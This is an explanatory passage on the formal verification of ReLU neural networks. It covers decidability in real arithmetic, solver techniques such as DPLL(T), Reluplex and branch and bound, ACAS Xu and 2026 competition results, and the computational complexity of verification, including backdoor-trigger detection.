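If the network has only ReLU units and units without an activation function, these statements add no expressive power. The previous section showed how to write a ReLU as two linear cases. A formula for one layer joins such descriptions of its units with "and". For two layers, the formula is "there are intermediate values z such that the first layer turns x into z and the second turns z into y", and further layers extend it in the same way. A program can replace every statement about a network with such a formula in time polynomial in the size of the original formula and its networks. The result is an ordinary formula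 of linear real arithmetic, which is decidable, so one algorithm can determine whether any given ReLU network has any given property in this language.

The language covers much more than a condition on an input and its output, because a formula can mention a network several times or mention several networks. Among the properties that Bollig writes in it are these:

- The network sorts its inputs.
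- Changing the order of the inputs does not change the output.
- Two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, always get the same decision.
- Two networks classify every input in some set identically, so that the smaller one can replace the larger.
- Every possible output is the network's output on some input.

The last of these needs a "for all" followed by a "there is", as in the single-ReLU example, while others need only one kind of quantifier.

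Isac and colleagues point out that every piecewise-linear function, not just ReLU, can be expressed in the same way. One example is max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers and is common in image classifiers.

The restriction to linear expressions excludes some properties. Robustness can be expressed if the distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel or the sum of the absolute changes, but not if it is Euclidean distance, which involves the squares of the changes. Expressing that requires a logic that allows variables to be multiplied together.

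### What happens with multiplication

Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers remains decidable when multiplication of variables is allowed. According to *Decision Procedures for First-Order Logic*, he had the proof before the Second World War, but it did not appear until 1948. The proof also eliminates quantifiers, though its method is much harder than Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Tarski's result means that robustness of a ReLU network under Euclidean distance is decidable too, as is any other property that can be written with polynomials.

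Tarski's student Mojżesz Presburger had shown in the 1920s that the integers with addition are decidable. Fourier–Motzkin elimination does not work for the integers, because it assumes there is always a number between two bounds. From 0 < x and x < 1 it derives 0 < 1, which is true, although no integer lies between 0 and 1. Presburger's procedure is more complicated because it has to handle such gaps. The integers with both addition and multiplication are undecidable.

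| Numbers | Operations and symbols, besides order | Is truth decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reals | addition | yes |
| Reals | addition, "is an integer" | yes |
| Reals | addition, multiplication | yes |
| Reals | addition, multiplication, exponential function | open problem |
| Integers | addition | yes |
| Integers | addition, multiplication | no |

The open problem matters for sigmoid networks, whose activation function contains an exponential.

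Multiplication makes the integers undecidable but not the reals, even though every integer is a real number, because formulas about integers can describe computations. A single number can store the state of a register program, for example as 2^a · 3^b · 5^k. The first program above halts with a = 0, b = 1 and k = 3, so its final state is stored as 3 · 125 = 375. A halting run is a finite list of such numbers, which a further code can pack into one number. Gödel developed this kind of coding and showed that addition and multiplication are enough to express it. "This program halts" then becomes "there is an integer that encodes a halting run", so deciding which sentences are true of the integers would decide the halting problem.

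The same coding would work in the reals if a formula could define the integers, but no formula built from addition, multiplication and order can. Tarski's procedure turns any formula about a single variable x into a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in x. A polynomial that is not always 0 has finitely many roots and changes sign only at those roots, so the numbers that satisfy the formula form a finite collection of points and intervals. The integers do not, because they are infinitely many isolated points. Linear real arithmetic stays decidable if we add either multiplication or a symbol for "is an integer", but becomes undecidable if we add both.

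Problems about real numbers can also be easier because there are more numbers to choose from. The equation x³ + y³ = z³ has a solution in positive real numbers, such as x = y = 1 and z = ∛2, but none in positive integers. Fermat's Last Theorem is the general claim that no integer exponent above 2 allows a solution in positive integers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians tried to settle it for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it.

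## How does a solver show that no counterexample exists?

A solver divides the query into cases by choosing one of the two linear pieces for some or all of the ReLUs, then looks for a contradiction among the linear constraints in each case. If it finds one in every case, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 cases, so the main difficulty is ruling out large numbers of them together.

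### The running example by hand

A ReLU is *active* if it passes on its input (r = z) and *inactive* if it returns 0. These are its two phases. The query for the maximum network and the property y ≤ 1 has eight combinations of phases, but the input bounds leave only two. Since x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1:

- z2 = x2 is never negative, so the second ReLU is active and r2 = x2.
- z3 = −x2 is never positive, so the third ReLU is inactive and r3 = 0.
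- z1 = x1 − x2 can be anything from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU can be in either phase.

If the first ReLU is active, y = x1, as in the previous section. If it is inactive, r1 = 0 and y = x2. Since x1 and x2 are at most 1 but the query requires y > 1, both cases are impossible and the property holds.

A program can reach the same contradiction by adding up constraints. In the active case, the sum is:

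```
  r1 + r2 − r3 − y = 0      output
  x1 − x2 − r1     = 0      first ReLU active
  x2 − r2          = 0      second ReLU active
  r3               = 0      third ReLU inactive
  ------------------------
  x1 − y           = 0      sum
```

But x1 is at most 1 and y is greater than 1, so x1 − y cannot equal 0. In the inactive case, the second line becomes −r1 = 0 and the sum becomes x2 − y = 0, which is impossible for the same reason.

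*Farkas' lemma* guarantees that this method works. A list of linear equations and inequalities has no solution if and only if some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, such as 0 < 0. A contradictory sum rules out a solution. The converse follows from Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Each step only adds multiples of earlier constraints, so the contradiction at the end is a weighted sum of the original constraints.

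*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the lemma for equations whose variables have lower and upper bounds. The proof is a list of weights, one for each equation. To check it, a program adds up the weighted equations, then replaces each variable by its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and by its lower bound if its coefficient is negative. This gives the largest value the sum could take. If that value is below 0, the constraints have no solution, because the sum has to equal 0.

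For the false property y ≤ 0.9, the query requires only y > 0.9, so x1 − y = 0 is no longer a contradiction. A linear solver can return the earlier counterexample (0.95, 0.4), and the search then stops without examining the inactive case.

### Combining a SAT solver with linear arithmetic

In a larger network, the input bounds leave many ReLUs undecided, so a solver needs a systematic way to try their phases. The standard design in SMT solvers is DPLL(T), named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the underlying SAT algorithm in the early 1960s. The T stands for the theory, here linear real arithmetic.

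Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable, P1, P2 and so on, which is true if the ReLU is active. A SAT solver handles these variables and knows nothing about the numbers. A second procedure handles the numbers by linear programming, the task of finding values that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The two work in a loop:

1. The SAT solver chooses a phase for one more ReLU.
2. The linear procedure checks whether the constraints still have a solution. A ReLU without a phase contributes only weak constraints, such as r ≥ 0.
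3. If there is a solution and it happens to satisfy every ReLU, it is a counterexample. If it violates some ReLU, the loop continues with another phase.
4. If there is no solution, the linear procedure reports which phases caused the contradiction. The SAT solver stores a *conflict clause*, which forbids that combination, and undoes some of its choices.

When no assignment of phases satisfies all the stored clauses, the query is unsatisfiable.

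Here is how this could go for the query with y > 1 if the solver did not first use the input bounds to fix phases:

1. The SAT solver makes P1 true, which leads to no contradiction yet. It then makes P2 false, so r2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2 − r3. This is at most 1, since x2 and r3 cannot be negative. The solver stores the clause ¬P1 ∨ P2.
2. With P1 still true, the clause forces P2 to be true. Now y = x1 − r3, which is again at most 1. The solver stores ¬P1 ∨ ¬P2. Together the two clauses force P1 to be false.
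3. With P1 false, r1 = 0. The SAT solver makes P2 false, so y = −r3, which is at most 0. It stores P1 ∨ P2.
4. That clause forces P2 to be true, so y = x2 − r3, which is at most 1. The solver stores P1 ∨ ¬P2, and no assignment satisfies all four clauses.

The search ruled out all eight combinations with four contradictions because the phase of the third ReLU never mattered. In a larger network with 300 ReLUs, if ten phases are enough for a contradiction, a single clause rules out 2^290 combinations.

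The cause of a contradiction also determines how far back the solver can go. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that was already present after the fifth. It can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth immediately, without trying their other phases.

### Reluplex

Many solvers use the simplex method as their linear procedure. It keeps a value for every variable so that all the equations hold, but temporarily allows some values to be outside their bounds. Each equation defines one variable, called a basic variable, in terms of non-basic variables, which the method can change directly. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the method looks for a non-basic variable in its equation that can change in the direction needed without leaving its own bounds. It then swaps the roles of the two variables (a *pivot*) and corrects the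 out-of-bounds value. If there is no such non-basic variable, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, extends the simplex method to ReLUs. It stores the input z and output r of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows r to differ from ReLU(z). It then changes one of the two to match the other, just as the simplex method corrects a value that is out of bounds.

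Suppose that it searches for an input on which the maximum network outputs at least 0.95. All variables start at 0.

1. y is too small, so Reluplex sets it to 0.95.
2. The equation y = r1 + r2 − r3 now fails, so it raises r1 to 0.95.
3. r1 is no longer the ReLU of z1, which is still 0, so it raises z1 to 0.95.
4. The equation z1 = x1 − x2 now fails, so it raises x1 to 0.95.

Every constraint now holds, so (0.95, 0) is a counterexample to y ≤ 0.9. Reluplex found it without splitting any ReLU into cases. Katz and colleagues work through a similar example on a network with two ReLUs, also without a split.

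For the true property, where a counterexample needs y > 1, corrections can go on forever. For instance, with r1 = 1 and x2 = 1, y = 2 satisfies all the linear constraints, but z1 is then at most 0, so r1 should be 0. To guarantee that the search ends, Reluplex counts the corrections to each ReLU and splits that ReLU into its two phases when the count reaches a limit, which was five in the experiments.

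Reluplex also tightens bounds during the search. If the bounds imply that z must be positive, the ReLU is active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of all the others.

### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2017

Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, all satisfiable, with a limit of four hours each. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The linear-programming solver Gurobi quickly solved the three queries that did not require it to split into cases, but ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex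 solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

They then checked the ten properties that they had written for ACAS Xu. These are some of the results, with total times over all the networks that Reluplex solved:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
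| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | all proved | 11 hours | 76,020 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours | 116,697 |

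The solver thus needed 58,914 splits for the strong-right property, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations. The counterexample in the last row confirmed that the network's output differed from that of the original lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

The solver refuted another property for 35 networks. This property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers later decided that violating it was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

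Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network, with five values of δ each. Reluplex proved robustness in 19 of the 25 cases and found counterexamples in the other six. Larger regions usually took longer to verify. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now rely less on solving linear programs exactly and more on bounds that are quick to compute. *Bound propagation* computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. In its simplest form, each range is an interval. For the maximum network, r1 and r2 each lie between 0 and 1 and r3 is 0, so y = r1 + r2 − r3 lies between 0 and 2. This proves y ≤ 2, but not y ≤ 1. The upper bound is too high because the calculation treats r1 and r2 as independent, although r1 can be 1 only if x2 is 0, and r2 can be 1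 only if x2 is 1.

Linear bounds take such connections into account. For z1 between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so r1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2. Substituting x1 − x2 for z1 gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2

which is at most 1.5. This is better than 2 but still does not prove the property.

Replacing the ReLU with such a bound is an *over-approximation*: it allows every output the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. If none of the allowed outputs violates the property, the property holds. If some do, the network may or may not be able to produce them. For example, the bound above allows y = 1.5 at the input (1, 1), where the network's real output is 1. A verifier that stops at this point can only return "unknown". Such a verifier is *incomplete* because it does not always reach an answer, even though every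 proof it reports can be correct.

In *branch and bound*, the verifier discards a case if its bound rules out a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the case in two and computes new bounds for each half. In the example, splitting on the first ReLU gives y = x1 in one half and y = x2 in the other. Both are at most 1, which completes the proof. For ReLU networks, this process always ends if the verifier splits on phases, because there are finitely many ReLUs, and once all their phases are fixed, the case is a linear program that a solver can solve exactly.

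A verifier can also split an input's range into smaller pieces, as several tools do on small networks. With the linear bound above, splitting would prove y ≤ 1.01 but never y ≤ 1, because the piece that contains (1, 1), however small, also contains inputs with x1 < x2 and inputs with x1 > x2. The first ReLU stays undecided on that piece, so the bound stays slightly above 1.

α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. When a ReLU is undecided, any line r ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the best slope depends on the property. According to the description by its developers that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the tool adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly changes numbers in the direction that improves the result. The "β" part includes the conditions that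 come from splits, such as z1 ≥ 0, in the calculation of the bounds. For smaller networks the tool can also call an exact solver for linear problems with yes-or-no choices.

NeuralSAT combines this approach with DPLL(T). It searches and learns clauses like a SAT solver, but its theory procedure uses over-approximations to detect contradictions.

### Learning clauses from proofs of unsatisfiability

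The simplest conflict clause forbids the combination of phases chosen so far. This is correct but rules out only the case the solver has just refuted. Isac and colleagues derive shorter clauses from the weights in Farkas' lemma. A phase goes into the clause only if the weighted sum uses a constraint that depends on it. In the first step of the DPLL(T) example, the sum used r3 ≥ 0, which holds in both phases of the third ReLU, so P3 did not appear in the clause.

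The sum may also use a bound that the solver derived earlier in the search. That bound has its own list of weights, so the algorithm traces these lists back until only the original constraints and chosen phases remain.

Isac and colleagues added this method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. To make a fair comparison, they switched off those of Marabou's optimisations that cannot yet produce proofs. The first test had 2,340 queries about robot navigation, and every version solved all of them. For the 214 unsatisfiable queries, the average times were:

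| Version of Marabou | Average time |
|---|---|
| No clause learning | 8.3 seconds |
| Clauses that forbid all chosen phases | 3.2 seconds |
| Clauses from the solver Gurobi | 3.1 seconds |
| Clauses from proofs | 2.3 seconds |

Satisfiable queries took slightly longer with clauses learned from proofs (0.066 seconds) than without any learning (0.054 seconds), because the extra processing takes time and most of these searches end quickly even without it.

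The second test used 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 30 hours each on a single processor. Marabou solved 175 without clause learning, and every version with clause learning solved all 180. On the queries that every version solved, clause learning cut the average time from 6,551 seconds to 2,550. The average fell to 2,204 when the solver also chose variables that appear often in recent clauses and occasionally restarted the search while keeping the clauses, both standard techniques in SAT solvers. An algorithm that shortened the clauses further made the solver slower, because shortening them took more time than it saved.

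The results were more mixed against highly optimised tools. Isac and colleagues tested properties that require certain ReLUs of an image classifier to be active or inactive. NeuralSAT and the full version of Marabou outperformed the new method on the simplest properties. The new method did better on queries with more complicated combinations of "and", "or" and "not", although the full version of Marabou was fastest on a set with narrow input ranges. NeuralSAT solved many of the satisfiable queries quickly by first looking for a counterexample with an adversarial attack, a heuristic search for inputs that the network gets wrong. Without the attack, it ran out of time or memory on all the queries in those groups.

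PICID builds on this work. It connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and writes out a proof that a separate program can check.

### The 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the four highest-ranked tools and for SuperSimple, which finished ninth:

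| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 |

The judges also counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's as incorrect. Marabou did not take part. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, branch and bound, and several other known techniques. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

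SuperSimple is a deliberately basic, incomplete verifier. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, which moves an input step by step towards violating the property while keeping it within the permitted range. If that fails, it tries bound propagation without splitting, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose to prove the property. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs. Most counterexamples in these benchmarks were therefore easy to find, but most proofs needed more than one pass of bound propagation.

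The difference varies greatly between benchmarks. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. That benchmark excludes images that basic bound propagation could verify.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. NeuralSAT solved 183. PyRAT took less than six seconds on each of the first 50. In 2017, Reluplex took hours or days on the same ten properties and failed to solve a few of them. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since all four newer tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

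The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and NeuralSAT proved 15, but some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each were harder for most tools. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 robustness properties and NeuralSAT proved 63, with a limit of 100 seconds per property, although ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proving all 200.

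One new set of benchmarks used six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14 percent of those for one network. The competition used 60 of the properties, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and NeuralSAT solved 20.

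## How hard is verification where it is decidable?

For a ReLU network, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether the property holds is coNP-complete. No known algorithm solves either problem quickly for every large network. Properties that mix "for all" with "there is" can be harder still.

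### NP and coNP

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Here the input is the network and the property, and n is the number of bits needed to write them down. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is this propositional formula satisfiable?" is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. "Is this formula valid?" is in coNP because an assignment that makes the formula false is a certificate for "no".

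A question is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time program can translate any question in NP into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard question would therefore give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. An NP-hard question that also belongs to NP is *NP-complete*. The definition of coNP-complete is the same, with coNP in place of NP.

### Why a counterexample is easy to check

Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether the verification query for a ReLU network is satisfiable is in NP. Their certificate for a network with n ReLUs is n bits that specify which ReLUs are active. Once these bits are fixed, each ReLU becomes a linear equation and an inequality, so the query becomes a linear program, which we can solve in polynomial time.

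For the maximum network and the false property y ≤ 0.9, the certificate could be "active, active, inactive". Then y = x1, and solving the linear program shows that y can be as large as 1. This is more than 0.9, so the query is satisfiable. For activation functions with more than two linear pieces, the certificate lists the piece each unit uses. If the property contains an "or", the certificate also includes which part is true.

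A more obvious certificate is the counterexample itself, which Katz and colleagues used in their 2017 proof. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange point out that the 2017 proof put no limit on how many digits those numbers need. If they needed exponentially many, no program could read the certificate in polynomial time. The linear program provides a limit. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that we can write in polynomially many digits, so every false property of a ReLU network has a short counterexample.

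### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proof translates 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into verification. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Bollig uses this example:

(X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ ¬X3) ∧ (¬X2 ∨ X3 ∨ X4)

The network has an input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and ¬X1 becomes 1 − x1. If r1, r2 and r3 are the values of a clause's three literals, the network computes

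1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3)

If all three literals are 0, this is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one is 1, the number inside the ReLU is 0 or less, so the result is 1. For the example, this gives:

```
c1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
c2 = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1)
c3 = 1 − ReLU(x2 − x3 − x4)
y  = c1 + c2 + c3
```

When every input is 0 or 1, y is the number of true clauses, and y = 3 means that the whole formula is true. But the network also accepts other numbers. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, so the literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and each clause counts as true, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The input condition cannot exclude 0.5, because linear inequalities joined by "and" that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

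The network therefore gets an extra output for each input:

z = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0 only if that distance is exactly 0.5, which means that x is 0 or 1. The query then requires y = 3 and z = 0 for each of the four inputs. Here are three inputs to the example network:

| x1, x2, x3, x4 | c1 | c2 | c3 | y | Each z | Satisfies the query? |
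|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | no |

The same construction works for every 3SAT formula, and the query is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. With n variables and m clauses, the network has 2n + m ReLUs (11 in the example), so a program can build it quickly. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

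The corresponding safety property is that no input gives y = 3 with every z equal to 0. This property holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so proving properties of ReLU networks is coNP-complete.

Katz and colleagues had the idea for this reduction, but their 2017 version tested the inputs with ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small number ε. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1, the result is between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that every x between 0 and 1 gives a result in that range. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs return 0. An input with 0.5 everywhere would therefore pass the test, and every formula would seem satisfiable. Katz and colleagues fixed the test in an extended version of their paper, but did not add the missing limit on digits. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself.

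### Simple networks that are still hard

Sälzer and Lange also fit the construction into a single hidden layer with one output. The output adds ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) for each variable x and subtracts ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3) for each clause.

If the inputs are between 0 and 1, each variable adds at most 0.5, and adds exactly 0.5 only at 0 or 1. When all inputs are 0 or 1, each false clause subtracts 1. The example has four variables, so the output is never above 2, and it reaches 2 only if the formula is satisfiable. Proving properties like "y < 2 for all inputs between 0 and 1" amounts to proving that formulas are unsatisfiable, even though this property looks as simple as the one for the maximum network.

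Complicated output conditions do not fundamentally change the problem either. Isac and colleagues show how to convert a query with any combination of linear conditions into the question of whether a single output can be at least 0.

Other restrictions do not make the problem easy:

- Every unit has at most two non-zero incoming weights (Sälzer and Lange).
- All weights and biases are 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number (also Sälzer and Lange).
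- The network has width 4, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), which proves hardness even for a version of the problem that tolerates a fixed error.

The difficulty does not come from the shape of the input region. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights. Deciding whether its nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight is NP-complete. For each edge between nodes i and j, their network computes ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi), multiplies it by the edge's weight, and adds up the results. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between them. The output can be positive for some input exactly when a suitable grouping exists, so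 deciding whether it can be positive is NP-hard.

Multiplying all the inputs of this network by a small positive number multiplies the output by the same number. So if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points as close to zero as we like. By changing the biases, we can move these points into any input region that has some volume. Verification therefore remains coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, for any such region and any upper limit on the output.

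### What the duality means for evidence

Deciding whether a counterexample exists takes the same time as deciding whether the property holds, because one answer is the reverse of the other. The two answers differ in how easily someone else can check them.

A counterexample is enough to show that a property is false. To prove a true property, a solver has to derive a contradiction in every case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Some true properties have short proofs, such as the two-case proof for the maximum network, but no known form of proof is short for every true property of every ReLU network.

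If every safe ReLU network had a short certificate of its safety, every question in coNP would have short certificates for "yes" as well as for "no", and NP would equal coNP. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ. They also expect P to differ from NP, which would rule out a polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks. If P equaled NP, NP would also equal coNP.

Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP both appear to have been open questions in late September 2026. One conclusion in Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, dated 25 September 2026, still depends on certain classes above NP not collapsing into one another, and they would collapse if either equality held.

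These results concern the worst case, so they are consistent with solvers' success on networks such as those of ACAS Xu. But they make it unlikely that any solver will be fast in every case.

Some properties that compare two runs of a network are no harder to verify than properties of a single run. For example, a lender may have to ensure that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises, and a security engineer may want to prove that a secret part of the input never affects the output. Wurm shows that verifying either property is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, which we can check by running the network twice.

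### Properties that mix quantifiers

A network is *surjective* if it can produce every possible output:

∀y ∃x N(x) = y

The negation is

∃y ∀x N(x) ≠ y

A counterexample is now an output y that the network never produces, such as −1 for a single ReLU. In a larger network, we cannot check a candidate y by running the network, because we have to prove that no input produces it. This is itself a verification problem, so the search for a counterexample requires a search over inputs for each candidate y.

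Surjectivity is still decidable for ReLU networks because linear real arithmetic is. Its complexity is easiest to describe with the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes whose first level contains NP and coNP. The second level contains questions of the form "is there a u such that for all v…" and "for all u, is there a v such that…", where u and v are short and a program can quickly check the rest. Each further level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for all".

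Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm applies this to neural networks, where the inputs determine every value inside the network, so describing the network adds no alternation. Surjectivity has two blocks (for every output, there is an input that produces it), so deciding it is at most at the second level.

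Froese and colleagues prove that surjectivity is only NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They show that the biases do not affect the answer, so we can set them to 0. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number. A network that produces both a positive and a negative output can therefore produce every number, so one input for each sign is enough as a certificate. The maximum network outputs 1 on (1, 1) and −1 on (−1, −1), so it is surjective. For two or more outputs, Froese and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that the problem is complete for the second level.

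Wurm does prove second-level completeness for detecting a backdoor trigger. The problem is to decide whether there is a patch of pixel values (the trigger) such that, for all images containing it, an image classifier gives a chosen label. The proof uses a network that counts true clauses, much like the one above. The pixels in the patch represent the variables after "there is", and the other pixels represent those after "for all".

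Therefore, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method can always detect triggers with a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary verifier. The proof assumes that the patch's pixels take values from a finite list. If they can be any real numbers, the value 0.5 is again a problem. It makes both a variable and its negation false in Wurm's network, so the reduction no longer works. Whether the real-valued version is equally hard is an open question.

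The known bounds are much higher without a limit on the number of quantifier alternations. For full linear real arithmetic, Bollig cites a doubly exponential upper bound, roughly 2^(2^n), on the size of the smallest automata for its formulas.

### Easier cases

If a network has no activation functions, the ordinary verification query is a linear program, so we can solve it in polynomial time. This depends on knowing the weights exactly. Wurm considers faults that shift the stored weights slightly, and asks whether any combination of shifts and inputs leads to a bad output. An unknown weight may then multiply a value that depends on other unknown weights, so the constraints are no longer linear.

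For purely linear networks, this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Tarski proved that this is decidable, but researchers believe it is harder than NP. Smaller tolerances do not make the problem easier. Wurm's proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional networks, and he leaves open how hard the problem is otherwise.

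A network with a fixed number of ReLUs is also easy to verify in theory, however many linear units it has. With ten ReLUs, there are at most 1,024 linear programs to solve. The same limit applies to a larger network if the input bounds leave only ten ReLUs that could be either active or inactive.

Verification is also tractable for networks with a fixed number of inputs and layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer. Such a network divides the input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and its output is linear on each. An algorithm can check the regions one by one in polynomial time if d and ℓ are constants.

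This number can still be enormous. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the bound is about 50^30, or 10^51. This is far below the number of combinations of phases, 2^300 (about 10^90), but no computer could check 10^51 regions one by one.

A much better general method is unlikely, because the same paper proves that going through the regions is essentially optimal under the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the widely used assumption that 3SAT requires exponential time. Deciding whether the output can be positive remains NP-hard when only the number of layers or only the number of inputs is fixed, even at two layers or one input.

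Some properties are easier to verify. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, but Froese, Grillo and Skutella give an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in the size of the layer, where d is the number of inputs. With five inputs, the first factor is 6^5 = 7,776, however many ReLUs the layer has.

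## When can the question be handed to a purely propositional solver?

A SAT solver can answer the question on its own when each of the network's inputs and internal units can take only finitely many values. Boolean variables can then describe the whole computation, and the property holds exactly when a propositional formula is a tautology. The simplest such networks allow two values per unit. Ordinary networks also qualify once a computer stores their numbers in a fixed number of bits, but their formulas are much larger.

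### A neuron that counts

In a *binarised* neural network, every weight and activation is +1 or −1. A unit outputs +1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. For example, a unit with weights 1, −1 and 1 and no bias outputs +1 when x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0.

Each of the terms x1, −x2 and x3 is +1 or −1, so their sum is at least 0 exactly when two or more of them are +1. Let p1, p2 and p3 be true when the corresponding input is +1, and let q be true when the output is +1. Then q is true exactly when at least two of p1, ¬p2 and p3 are true:

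| x1, x2, x3 | x1 − x2 + x3 | True among p1, ¬p2, p3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
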